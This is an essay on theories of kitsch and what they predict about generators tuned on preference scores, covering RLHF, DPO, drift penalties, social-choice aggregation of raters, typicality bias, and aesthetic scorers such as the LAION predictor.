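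Some admired paintings also come close to kitsch. Kulka says this of Renoir's *The Large Bathers* (1887), which he finds unoriginal, emotionally charged and not very enriching if one ignores its history. That history matters because Renoir had not built his career on playing safe. About a decade earlier, a Paris critic had compared his nudes to rotting flesh because of their green and violet patches.

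Schmalzried's distinction between kitsch and the kitschy deals with these cases better than Kulka's exemptions do. In ESPES, she uses it to explain how people can believe both that kitsch and art exclude each other and that some art is kitsch. Renoir's bathers can be kitschy and still be art. Kulka's conditions are a good guide to what makes something kitschy, but they are less reliable for telling kitsch from art.

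### The second tear

Poor art does no harm to anyone who ignores it, but many critics think kitsch is also morally bad. McBride describes a discourse in which kitsch is said to crudely manipulate people's feelings for commercial or political ends.

The most famous version of the charge is in Milan Kundera's novel *The Unbearable Lightness of Being* (1984). An American senator watches four children run across the grass and declares that this is happiness. Sabina, a painter who has left communist Czechoslovakia, wonders how he can know, since three of the children might be about to beat up the fourth. Kundera describes two tears. People shed the first because it is nice to see children running on the grass, and the second because it is nice to be moved by this together with all mankind. He thinks the second tear makes kitsch kitsch.

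The pleasure behind the second tear isn't always a fault. People also enjoy being moved together at weddings, and few would call that a vice. It becomes a fault when people are so pleased with their own tenderness that they stop paying attention to what moved them. The senator does this, since he doesn't look long enough to see what the children are doing.

In a passage that Klinge and colleagues quote, Scruton writes that kitsch deceives consumers into thinking they feel something deep when they feel "nothing at all". This is hard to believe of someone in tears. Kulka more plausibly holds that buyers think they love the way a picture is painted when they really love its subject, such as kittens.

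But many buyers don't mistake kitsch for art. Someone who brings home an Eiffel Tower magnet wants to remember Paris. Aziz Alfailakawi, writing in ESPES, cites Cheryl Fok's observation that magnets in museum shops aren't presented as great art. Ryynänen (2018), in *Contemporary Kitsch*, finds that the word once referred more to pretentious pseudo-art than to cute everyday objects, which people now widely accept. The charge of faking art therefore fits fewer of the things people call kitsch than it did in Greenberg's time.

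### Solomon answers the charges

The American philosopher Robert Solomon suspected that critics of kitsch were really uncomfortable with tender feelings. His article "On Kitsch and Sentimentality" (1991) treats sentimentality as an appeal to such feelings, finds nothing wrong with that in itself, and addresses the usual charges against it one by one.

One charge against kitsch is that it manipulates its audience. Solomon objects that this treats emotions as intruders instead of as part of the person who has them. Thomas Küpper, in ESPES, gives a further reason to doubt the charge, arguing that kitsch works through an implicit contract in which people let a work steer their feelings for a while and so keep some control even as they give in. This seems right about someone who chooses a film in order to cry. But the charge still applies to propaganda, and to an advertiser who shows a puppy to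 people waiting for the football to resume. Those viewers never agreed to have their feelings steered, and the advertiser wants their tenderness in order to sell them insurance.

Solomon answers the charge of falseness by arguing that feelings about an imaginary child are second-hand but still real. He also argues that a sweet picture need not misrepresent the world, since every emotion is selective. An angry person notices insults, and a person in love notices charms.

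The British philosopher Mary Midgley had made a stronger form of this charge in 1979. She defined sentimentality as misrepresenting the world to indulge our feelings, and worried that readers who get used to Dickens's saintly Little Nell won't be able to deal with real girls. Solomon's point about selective emotions doesn't remove this worry, since a selective emotion can still give people false expectations. Philosophers can't settle whether Little Nell has that effect on readers by analysing the word "sentimental", because it depends on how readers actually respond.

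Solomon thinks the charge that sentiment is cheap owes a lot to snobbery. "Cheap" can describe a feeling that comes easily, but it also describes inexpensive goods and, by association, the people who buy them. Parents feel tender towards a baby without effort, and nobody thinks less of the feeling for that. Joseph Kupfer (1996) makes the charge without the snobbery, arguing that sentimental people simplify their responses to get a quick emotional resolution. That is a reason to want other kinds of art as well, but it doesn't make the quick resolution wrong.

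Solomon points out that the charge of self-indulgence moves the blame from the picture to the viewer. Alfailakawi compares this to eating too much cake, where we seldom blame the cake for being too enticing. But people do blame companies that design snacks to be hard to stop eating, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

In "Sweet Kitsch" (1992), Kathleen Higgins argues that kitsch depends on both the viewer and the object. As Alfailakawi explains her view, an object is kitsch only in relation to an audience, when it resonates with desires and beliefs that they are mostly unaware of. But she grants that many objects seem designed to get this response, because they are simple and attractive, idealise their subjects, and offer effortless catharsis. Since the response depends partly on the viewer, there can be no definite list of kitsch objects, and Alfailakawi infers that even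 Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* might be kitsch for somebody. He concludes that some kitsch may well be immoral, but that nobody has shown that kitsch as such is immoral.

Solomon's defence of tender feelings does not answer another of Kundera's charges, that kitsch excludes everything people find unacceptable about human life, starting with excrement. This is unfair to any single picture, since a painter who shows a peaceful child isn't denying that children scream, but it is a serious charge against a government that permits no other pictures. The senator's smile reminds Sabina of the communist leaders who beamed down at parades, and Kundera writes that under such leaders doubt and irony must be excluded too. But where people are free to see through kitsch, he finds it as touching as any other human weakness, and he adds that nobody is superman enough to escape it completely.

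## What do these theories predict about a generator trained on preference scores?

Klinge and colleagues go further than Kundera. They think an LLM working without a human can hardly avoid kitsch, and they find it hard to imagine training that would fix this. The theories of kitsch don't support such a strong claim, but they support several predictions that experiments could refute.

### From training to kitsch

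The argument matches Kulka's conditions to features of training. Broad feelings such as love and nostalgia are bound to be more common in the training text than any one complicated feeling, so the model will tend to produce stock emotions. Sampling can also strengthen the bias of next-token training towards the usual wording. Top-k sampling, for example, discards all but the k most likely next tokens. If k is 50, the word in 51st place can't appear, even if a poet would have chosen it. RLHF also moves the output towards whatever raters like.

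The remaining condition is that kitsch doesn't enrich our associations. Klinge and colleagues argue that LLM output meets it because artists try to communicate something, whereas an LLM has no inner life and therefore nothing to communicate. Koller, summarising the paper's first version in 2025, took this as "given and trivial". In the later version, Klinge and colleagues consider LLM agents that write themselves an inner monologue, but dismiss them because an LLM wrote the monologue, which must therefore be kitsch as well.

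Gyburg Uhlmann reached a similar conclusion from literary theory in *The Even Sheen of AI* (2025). As Klinge and colleagues summarise it, Uhlmann thinks "kitsch" describes LLM output more precisely than "hallucination" or "bullshit" does. The output is homogeneous because it repeats familiar plots and simple structures from the training data, and it moves readers without making them think. If Uhlmann is right, a base model should produce kitsch even before any training on preference scores.

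### Gaps in the argument

Imitating the training data adds kitsch only if the model exaggerates what is already common. Suppose 30% of love poems are about plain heartbreak and the other 70% are about a thousand more particular feelings. Heartbreak is far more common than any other feeling, but a model that imitated the poems faithfully would write about something else 70% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that when models are trained to imitate a set of examples, their outputs sometimes vary less than the examples and sometimes more, depending on the model and the data. Further training on the examples brought the variety closer to that of the examples in both cases.

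The lack of artistic intention is also weak evidence that a generator's output is kitsch. An LLM's summary of a tax form has no artistic intention behind it, and nobody would call it kitsch. If kitsch is fake art, somebody has to pass it off as art. A generator has no artistic aim to betray, although the person who posts its pictures might have one. The dismissal of the inner monologue is circular because it assumes that whatever an LLM writes is kitsch. Kulka's condition is about the audience's associations, so a reader could in principle get a new thought from a sentence that nobody meant.

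RLHF leads to mass appeal only if the raters resemble the public. Krea's raters were in-house annotators, and a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs for Olmo 3, a language model with published training data. Raters also compare two outputs briefly, whereas someone who buys a picture lives with it. A generator trained on preference scores may therefore produce whatever wins a quick comparison, or its outputs may reflect a specialist taste that the public doesn't share.

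"Nearly inevitable" is also too strong a claim about current training methods. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of Olmo 3 trained differently from the same base model. Two versions were trained to imitate example answers, then with direct preference optimization (DPO), then with reinforcement learning, and kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Versions trained from the base model with only reinforcement learning, which rewarded skills such as mathematics and coding, kept 93%.

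So training beyond the base model doesn't have to narrow the output. But none of those rewards was for good stories, and an AI judge preferred these versions' stories to the base model's only about half the time. It preferred the other two versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The comparison doesn't show whether a model can learn to please readers without losing its variety.

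### Six predictions

A more defensible claim is that tuning on preference scores makes kitsch the usual result. This leads to six predictions.

| Prediction | Theory behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scorers favour recognisable, cheerful, conventional subjects and mark down difficult or ugly ones | Greenberg on predigested art; Kulka's conditions on emotion and recognition | Scorers rate equally well-made difficult works just as highly |
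| 2. Tuned generators return a pleasing default even when the user asks for something else | Broch on recipes; Kundera on what kitsch excludes | They produce bleak or ugly work on request as reliably as pretty work |
| 3. Surface variety survives while structure converges | Adorno on pseudo-individualization | Structure stays varied, or the surface narrows just as much |
| 4. People like tuned outputs more and also find them kitschier | Schmalzried on enjoyment as the function of kitsch | People like them less, or find them no kitschier |
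| 5. The advantage shrinks with repeated viewing and among trained judges | Kulka on enrichment; Eco on rereading | The preference is as strong at the tenth viewing, and experts share it |
| 6. Tuning on approval adds kitsch that imitation alone would not | Avenarius on broad appeal; Broch on aiming at the effect | Base models are just as kitschy on the same prompts |

Research in psychology also supports the prediction about scorers. Klinge and colleagues cite the hedonic fluency model, which holds that people like things more when they are easier to process. In experiments, people preferred familiar symbols, typical examples of a category and clear outlines. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) extends the idea to prose, arguing that if raters reward typical writing, tuned models will produce what the critic Roland Barthes called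 "readerly" texts, which leave the reader little to do. A fair test of the prediction needs prompts for something difficult or ugly. Otherwise a scorer might give a grim picture a low score only because the prompt was for a birthday party.

It is hard to tell whether a generator has returned a pleasing default, because the default can look like what the user asked for. The image generator Midjourney has a setting called "weird", and Lorusso (2024), in *Deepdreaming Willy Wonka*, calls its typical result "normie weird", meaning the dreamlike, vaguely Surrealist picture that people expect a weird picture to be. A checker who asked only whether the picture was strange would pass it. An experimenter could instead have people describe a weird picture before they see any, then count how many of the generated pictures fit the descriptions. Requests for plain ugliness or sadness are easier to check.

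Comparing tuned models with base models is awkward because base models often ignore instructions. A base model that fails to draw a bleak harbour may simply not have followed the prompt. The most useful comparison is between a tuned model's success with bleak requests and with cheerful ones.

Adorno's idea of pseudo-individualization already has some support. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in wording separately from variety in meaning. In stories written by one of the tuned versions of Olmo 3, variety in wording scored 0.80, up from 0.23 for the base model, while variety in meaning scored 0.20, down from 0.54. But similarity of meaning isn't quite the same as similarity of structure. Two stories about a lost dog can score as similar in meaning and have quite different plots. The stories were still logically distinct by another measure in the same study, which checks whether the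 statements in two outputs contradict each other. A test of Adorno's claim would need to compare plots, endings or the order of events.

People might like tuned outputs more just because they are better made, so liking alone isn't evidence of kitsch. Klinge and colleagues therefore asked readers of short stories which story they enjoyed more and which was kitschier.

The theories disagree about why repeated viewing changes people's response to a picture. Kulka's view implies that people will tire of a kitsch picture because they have nothing left to find in it. Two critics describe something similar in AI art. Grba finds that Emi Kusano's AI videos, in which images continually turn into other images, fascinate viewers at first but soon lose their interest. Lorusso compares dreamlike AI pictures to the endless variations on Dalí's melting clocks, which people meet with indifference and eventually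 annoyance. These are individual critics' reports, and neither critic measured anyone's response over time.

Hedonic fluency suggests instead that repetition makes things easier to process and therefore more likeable. A difficult picture has more to gain from this than an easy one, so the gap could close because people come to like the difficult picture more. An experiment that recorded only the gap would confirm the prediction without showing whether anyone had tired of the kitsch. The experiment should measure liking for each picture separately and hide which ones came from AI, since trained judges may rate a picture lower if they know AI made it.

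### Averages, prompts and sampling

A well-known alternative explanation is the training data. In *Mean Images*, the artist Hito Steyerl argues that generated pictures show what is probable and converge on the average of what developers took from the web. She asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for a picture of herself and got the face of an elderly woman. She reads the result as an approximation of how society sees her, and calls it "mean" in several senses, including shabby and nasty.

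A generator doesn't literally average pictures, however. If half the cars in the training photographs are red and half are blue, a good imitator draws some red cars and some blue ones, not purple ones. Steyerl's portrait also fits the theory of kitsch badly, because kitsch is flattering and the portrait is not. The average photograph on the web is probably dull and poorly lit. Averaging would make generated pictures look ordinary, so something else must explain why so many look prettier than that.

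The prettiness could come from the people who write the prompts. McCormack, Llano and colleagues analysed over 3 million prompts in *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (2024) and found that they mostly concern surface looks and popular, conventional imagery. Many users wanted colouring books, fantasy art or Christmas cards, and a kitsch picture can fulfil a request for a Christmas card. Max Read, writing about viral AI pictures in 2023, blames influencers who want popular images to promote some other business, but he also suspects that the models tend towards kitsch whoever writes the prompt.

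Grba puts much of the blame on professional artists. They leave a generator's recognisable look in place or fail to disguise it, make weak criticisms of AI, rely on human-like figures, and repeat earlier works without acknowledging them. Festivals and the art market then reward the results. In one case, the tool seems to be at fault instead. The makers of the film *Report 5923* tried to avoid Midjourney's usual style by putting technical terms in their prompts and making the main character an old woman, yet Grba still found the generator's marks throughout the film. But the mark Grba singles out is badly drawn hands, which are errors rather than a pleasing default. Experimenters can remove the influence of users and artists by writing neutral prompts themselves and giving every model the same ones.

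Read adds another cause, the guardrails that companies build because they don't want their products to make anything "challenging". Guardrails could explain why a generator avoids corpses, but not why it adds a golden sunset to a picture of a harbour.

Sampling settings, mainly temperature, can also make output more conventional without changing the model. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose three possible words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 1, these stay the same. At 0.5, they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, so the unusual word has nearly disappeared. A comparison between models is therefore fair only if they use the same settings. Sampling doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found similar convergence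 with looser settings.

The same study is the most direct challenge to the prediction that training for approval adds something to imitation. Fortier and colleagues trained a base model on about 1,000 examples of instructions and answers, with no preference tuning. They added 30 metaphors that showed the format but didn't mention time or rivers. When asked for metaphors about time, the model still used the river most often. The researchers then added one example that called time a sandwich. The model didn't pick it up, and still used the river 48% of the time. It needed five to seven copies of the example to learn the sandwich metaphor. The tendency to compare time to a river was evidently already in the base model, without any training on raters' preferences.

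In the larger models that Fortier and colleagues tested, answers to the same question were already very similar after training on example answers, and DPO made them only slightly more so. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) calls DPO the main cause of lost variety. It collected ten answers to each of 200 questions from each of three versions of one model, and grouped answers that shared much of their wording. The base model averaged 9.3 groups per question, the version trained on example answers 8.6, and the version with DPO 8.0, so the two stages reduced variety by about the same amount on this measure. The paper bases its claim about DPO on the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group, which rose from 1.5% to 4% at that stage.

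Neither result cleanly separates imitation from approval, because models often imitate work that somebody's approval has already shaped. Some of the example answers for one version of Olmo 3 came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned on preferences. Similarly, Varnelis, in *California Forever or, the Aesthetics of AI images*, cites an analysis of 12 million pictures from a collection used to train Stable Diffusion. An aesthetic predictor had selected the pictures, and the most common artist among them was Thomas Kinkade, who painted glowing cottages for the mass market. A generator trained on those pictures could produce glowing cottages before any preference tuning, and people's approval would still be part of the reason.

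## Why would pooling many people's preferences narrow what is made?

Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid, two Russian émigré artists in the United States, made paintings from pooled preferences long before anyone tuned a generator on preference scores. They hired a Boston polling firm, which telephoned 1,001 American adults in December 1993 and questioned each for about 24 minutes, according to Dia Center for the Arts' *USA's Most Wanted*. The pollsters asked about colour, size, subject and style separately. Komar and Melamid then combined the popular answers in one painting, *America's Most Wanted*, and the unpopular ones in another.

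ARTMargins' *This is Not a Book* describes a painting made the size of a dishwasher because 67% of people wanted that size. The painting shows a blue landscape with George Washington beside a lake, some modern holidaymakers, and a hippo bellowing in the water.

The artists repeated the exercise in more than a dozen countries. Gill, in *Artist Web Projects Spotlight*, calls the results astonishingly consistent. People nearly everywhere wanted a landscape in a nineteenth-century style and disliked geometric abstraction. The French preferred nudes to clothed figures. Gill says only the Dutch favoured abstraction, but The Independent puts the Dutch vote for pure abstraction at 43% and says the artists "took licence" from it, perhaps for the sake of variety.

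Melamid had meant to paint different pictures for different income groups. He told The Nation (1994) that he and Komar gave up the idea because every group wanted much the same blue landscape. If tastes are that uniform, pooling them does little harm, since a picture that suits the average person suits nearly everyone.

Yet the most wanted painting can be one that nobody wants, because nobody in the poll chose a whole painting. The philosopher Arthur Danto raised this possibility in the title of his essay on the project, "Can it be the Most Wanted Painting even if nobody Wants it?" Suppose one person wants a picture with a lake and Washington, another wants Washington and a hippo, and a third wants a lake and a hippo. Each item gets two votes out of three, so a painter who follows the majority includes all three and produces a picture nobody asked for.

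According to FAD Magazine, Danto attributed the agreement between countries to the international calendar industry, which had spread such landscapes around the world. Melamid blamed the poll. People in Bayonne, New Jersey, had seen the two artists at work, and one young man offered $1,000 for a painting that Melamid considered elite and not at all kitschy. The young man might never have described such a painting to a pollster.

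*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry about the raters who judge AI output. It points out that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked. In ratings of harmfulness, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

When the pollsters asked Americans what they would commission if money were no object, the most popular choice was a portrait of themselves, their children or the like. This answer would be a problem even for a perfect poll, because a thousand people who give it agree on a kind of picture but each want a different one. A portrait of one person's daughter would get low ratings from the other 999.

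### What the drift penalty allows

Raters of a generator's output compare whole pictures or texts, so they can reject a picture that includes the hippo. Their choices can still narrow the output, and how much depends on β, the strength of the drift penalty.

Write p_base(y) and p(y) for the probabilities that the frozen copy and the working copy give to an output y, and r(y) for its score. The average that tuning maximises is then

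the sum over all y of p(y) × [r(y) − β log(p(y)/p_base(y))]

When the probabilities are as good as they can be, moving a tiny amount from one output to another gains nothing. The gain from adding a little probability to y is

r(y) − β log(p(y)/p_base(y)) − β

so this quantity has to be the same for every output. Calling it a constant and solving for p(y) gives

p*(y) = p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

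where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A generator tuned perfectly would therefore keep its old probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output the frozen copy could produce keeps a probability above zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from that formula. Both papers are right about the mathematics, but an output with a probability of one in a billion is effectively missing in practice.

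The size of the effect is easiest to see by comparing two outputs, since Z then cancels:

p*(y₁)/p*(y₂) = p_base(y₁)/p_base(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a light penalty. At that setting, a score advantage of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that with no penalty, the best strategy is to produce the top-scoring output every time.

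### Two groups and a compromise

Suppose half of the raters love austere abstraction and hate lurid horror, while the other half have the opposite taste. Both halves quite like sunlit harbour scenes.

| Style | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (abstraction) | 2 | −2 |
| C (harbour) | 1 | 1 |
| B (horror) | −2 | 2 |

If each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, group 1 picks C over A 27% of the time and group 2 does so 95% of the time. Together they pick C over A 61% of the time. They also pick C over B 61% of the time, and they split evenly between A and B. The developers train the reward model on these pooled choices without including data on who made them, and it scores C about 0.45 above A and B.

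If a generator starts with equal shares of the three styles and is tuned with β at 0.1, C's advantage is a factor of exp(4.5), or about 90. C then makes up about 98% of the output, and A and B about 1% each. The harbour is nobody's favourite, but it almost completely replaces both favourites. With β at 1 and the same votes, C would make up only 44%.

Pooling doesn't always produce a compromise. Suppose both groups find harbours insipid and value C at −1. Each group still ranks C second, but group 1 picks C over A only 5% of the time and group 2 picks it 73% of the time, so C wins 39% of its comparisons overall. With β at 0.1, C's share falls to about half a per cent, and A and B split the rest equally. In this example, C gains from pooling only if both groups value it above 0, which is halfway between the values they give their favourite and the style they hate.

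Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) say in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* that tuned image models are aligned to "an imaginary, abstract person". They also cite developers who argue that averaging tastes leads to pictures that make nobody happy. In the example, though, the harbour wins because both groups are fairly happy with it, while pictures that neither group likes lose.

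The compromise gives raters more value on average than random dictatorship, a rule that picks a rater at random each time and produces that rater's favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies this rule because it gives people no reason to lie about their preferences. Under it, half the pictures would be A and half B, and the average value to each group would be 0. A generator that nearly always draws harbours gives everyone about 1. But the raters lose the chance of a 2, which each group could have had from its own generator.

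Kitsch has an advantage in such a vote because a picture that relies on stock emotions is likely to have some value to every group. A difficult picture may lose even if it is worth more to the people who like it.

### Reward models as vote counts

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general rule that this example follows. Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks outputs by the average share of comparisons each wins against all the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate gets more points for a higher place.

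*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that the Borda count favours consensus candidates and can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank a photograph of a storm first, a sunset second and a diagram third, while the other 40 rank the sunset first, the diagram second and the storm third. The storm beats both the sunset and the diagram by 60 to 40, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. The sunset wins 40% of its comparisons with the storm and all of its comparisons with the diagram, an average of 70%, so the Borda count ranks it first.

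A reward model trained on these votes would score the sunset about 0.3 above the storm. With β at 0.1 and equal starting shares, the tuned generator would produce the sunset about 95% of the time, although most raters liked the storm best. If the diagram were removed, the storm would win. So the result depends partly on which outputs the developers include in the comparison, even when nobody is interested in the losing ones.

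The theorem depends on its assumptions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that training matches the majority's choice between any two outputs if a single person judges each pair. It also cites a proof that, as the number of annotators grows, the majority's preferences almost certainly form a cycle, such as most people preferring the storm to the sunset, the sunset to the diagram, and the diagram to the storm. No set of scores can represent a cycle, because the storm would have to score higher than itself.

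A vote count also doesn't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For poorer students, the same information may determine whether they can afford to go. If users scored each answer and the developers averaged the scores, the large benefit to poorer students could outweigh the majority's slight annoyance. If users instead choose between two answers, the one that mentions the grant loses most of the votes, and the chatbot stops mentioning it.

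Some information about strength of feeling remains, because people choose less consistently between things they value almost equally. The harbour example depends on this. If every rater always picked the style they valued more, C would win exactly half of its comparisons whether its value was 1 or −1, the three styles would tie, and tuning would not change their shares.

Someone who defends difficult art might therefore prefer marks to comparisons, because high marks from a few people who love a picture could save it. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system which caters to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the two methods give the same ranking when disagreement is only random noise of the same kind for every output. That condition is plausible for sharpness or correct anatomy, where raters mostly want the same thing, but much less plausible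 for horror.

### A preference for the familiar

The harbour won because two groups disagreed, but another cause would narrow what is made even if all the raters had the same taste. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call it typicality bias, the tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good outputs. They base the idea on psychological findings like those behind the hedonic fluency model. Danto's calendars would have worked in much the same way, by making blue landscapes familiar.

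A base model is a convenient measure of familiarity, because it has learned which texts are common. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the score as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_base(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the output and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the tuned generator gives

p*(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good outputs, only the first factor matters. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the tuned generator raises the old probabilities to the sixth power. Three equally good jokes with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% before tuning would end up with about 95%, 4% and 0.4%. Tuning can produce this narrowing even if raters' preference for the familiar only breaks ties.

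To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability was also rated more helpful. It tended to be, with an α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another.

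There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, the more probable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, which is a fair reason to find it more helpful. Second, Zhang and colleagues used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For answers 100 tokens long, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is the same as 0.0057 on the total, so with β at 0.1 the exponent would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7. The bias could still matter, because an answer whose log-probability is higher by 0.3 per token would gain 0.17 in score, enough to multiply its advantage by about 5.5.

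Adding more raters doesn't remove a bias they all share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that such biases persist however much preference data developers collect, and that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve them.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no training. The user asks for five stories, each with its probability, instead of one. The researchers reason that a tuned model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but a typical range when asked for a range of jokes, and that this range is close to what the model learned from its original training data.

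The paper prints three stories produced by a direct request for one beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and another about a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as direct requests on a computer measure of variety. People rated pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The ratings were 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 when the model was asked for several jokes without probabilities, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order.

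The gains suggest that tuning hides variety more than it destroys it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tulu 3, a family of models with public versions from each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4% for variety in its poems. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after DPO, while verbalized sampling still scored about 30% after DPO. Raters' preferences can't explain the whole drop with direct requests, because much of it came before DPO began.

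*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a more extreme version of the same gap. When asked to choose evenly among several options, tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, though they could describe an even distribution. For some choices, the favoured option was over a million times as likely as the alternative, a difference too large for any permitted temperature setting to remove.

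### Narrowing without a crowd

A generator can be narrow without pooling. Suppose the developers had collected choices only from group 1 and kept β at 0.1. Abstraction would then score 1 above the harbour and 4 above horror, and would take more than 99.99% of the output, making this generator even narrower than the pooled one. In the version where both groups disliked harbours, pooling gave an even mix of abstraction and horror, which was far more varied than what a generator trained on either group alone would have produced.

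A large score gap relative to β causes most of the narrowing in these examples. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows this for a choice between two outputs. If the frozen copy gives them equal shares, tuning raises the raters' shares of the vote to the power 1/β. A 60–40 split stays 60–40 when β is 1, but becomes about 98–2 when β is 0.1. Even a 55–45 preference between two synonyms, which hardly anyone would care about, becomes 88–12. A single rater who picked one synonym 55% of the time would have the same effect as a population divided 55 to 45.

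A heavier penalty, however, can preserve a lopsided starting point against the raters' wishes, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows. Suppose the frozen copy gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1%, and 60% of raters prefer the rare answer. With β at 1, the tuned model gives the rare answer only about 1.5% of the time. Experiments on two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, confirmed that minority preferences can disappear in this way. GX-Chen and colleagues add that changing β does not affect the ratio between outputs with equal scores, so if one of two equally good answers starts out nine times as common as the other, it will still be nine times as common after tuning.

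Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that without a penalty even that ratio will grow. Suppose two good answers score 1 and have shares of 40% and 20%, while a bad answer scores 0 and has the remaining 40%. The average score is 0.6, so each good answer beats it by 0.4. But training adjusts an answer in proportion to how often it comes up, so the upward adjustment is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the common good answer and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the rare one. The common answer then comes up more often and gets a still bigger adjustment. This happens only if some answer scores worse, because if all the answers scored the same, none would be above average and training would not change their shares.

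Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with four equally good regions. A fixed rule determined the rewards, so there were no raters to disagree or to favor the familiar. Training with ordinary GRPO still put most of the output in one region.

An experiment could separate the two causes by tuning one generator on everyone's choices and several others each on a single person's choices, all with the same β. If pooling causes the narrowing, the personal generators should together cover a range that the pooled generator can't, even if each one's range is narrow. Comparing only a base model with a tuned one can't separate the two causes.

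## What do picture scorers reward, and what do tuned image models produce?

Most experiments on image generators make only that comparison, or test a scorer with no generator involved. But they show which pictures score highly, whether a tuned generator still makes something bleak or ugly when asked, and how its pictures differ from those it made before tuning.

### Paris streets and abstract paintings

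Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures that scored well on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded the non-profit LAION, built this predictor on his own. It scores pictures from 1 to 10. Researchers also use it to evaluate finished generators, and some tune generators directly on its scores, as in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025).

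In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined the predictor's scores on three collections. One was LAION's training set of about 1.2 billion web pictures that had scored at least 4.5. The others were 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia. The WikiArt artists are mostly Western and worked between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s. Taylor and colleagues treated 6.5 as a high score because researchers often train generators on pictures that score above it.

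| WikiArt group | Works | Median score | Works scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 168 |
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 5.22 | 0 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |

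Cortès and Blanchard painted the streets of Paris, and nearly all their pictures in the collection scored above 6.5. These pictures account for much of the lead that cityscapes have over other subjects. If WikiArt lists them all as cityscapes, excluding them would cut the share of cityscapes that reach 6.5 from 12% to about 4%, the same as for landscapes. No abstract painting reached 6.

High scores don't show that Cortès and Blanchard painted kitsch, because pictures that few critics would call kitsch also score highly. Only 177 of the museum's images reached 6.5, and the artists with the most were Hokusai (32) and Hiroshige (23), both famous for Japanese landscape prints. A Hokusai landscape and a Paris street by Cortès are both pleasant views that anyone can recognise at once, so the predictor rewards something close to Kulka's condition that viewers identify the subject without effort.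 It doesn't measure whether the picture adds anything to viewers' idea of Mount Fuji or Paris.

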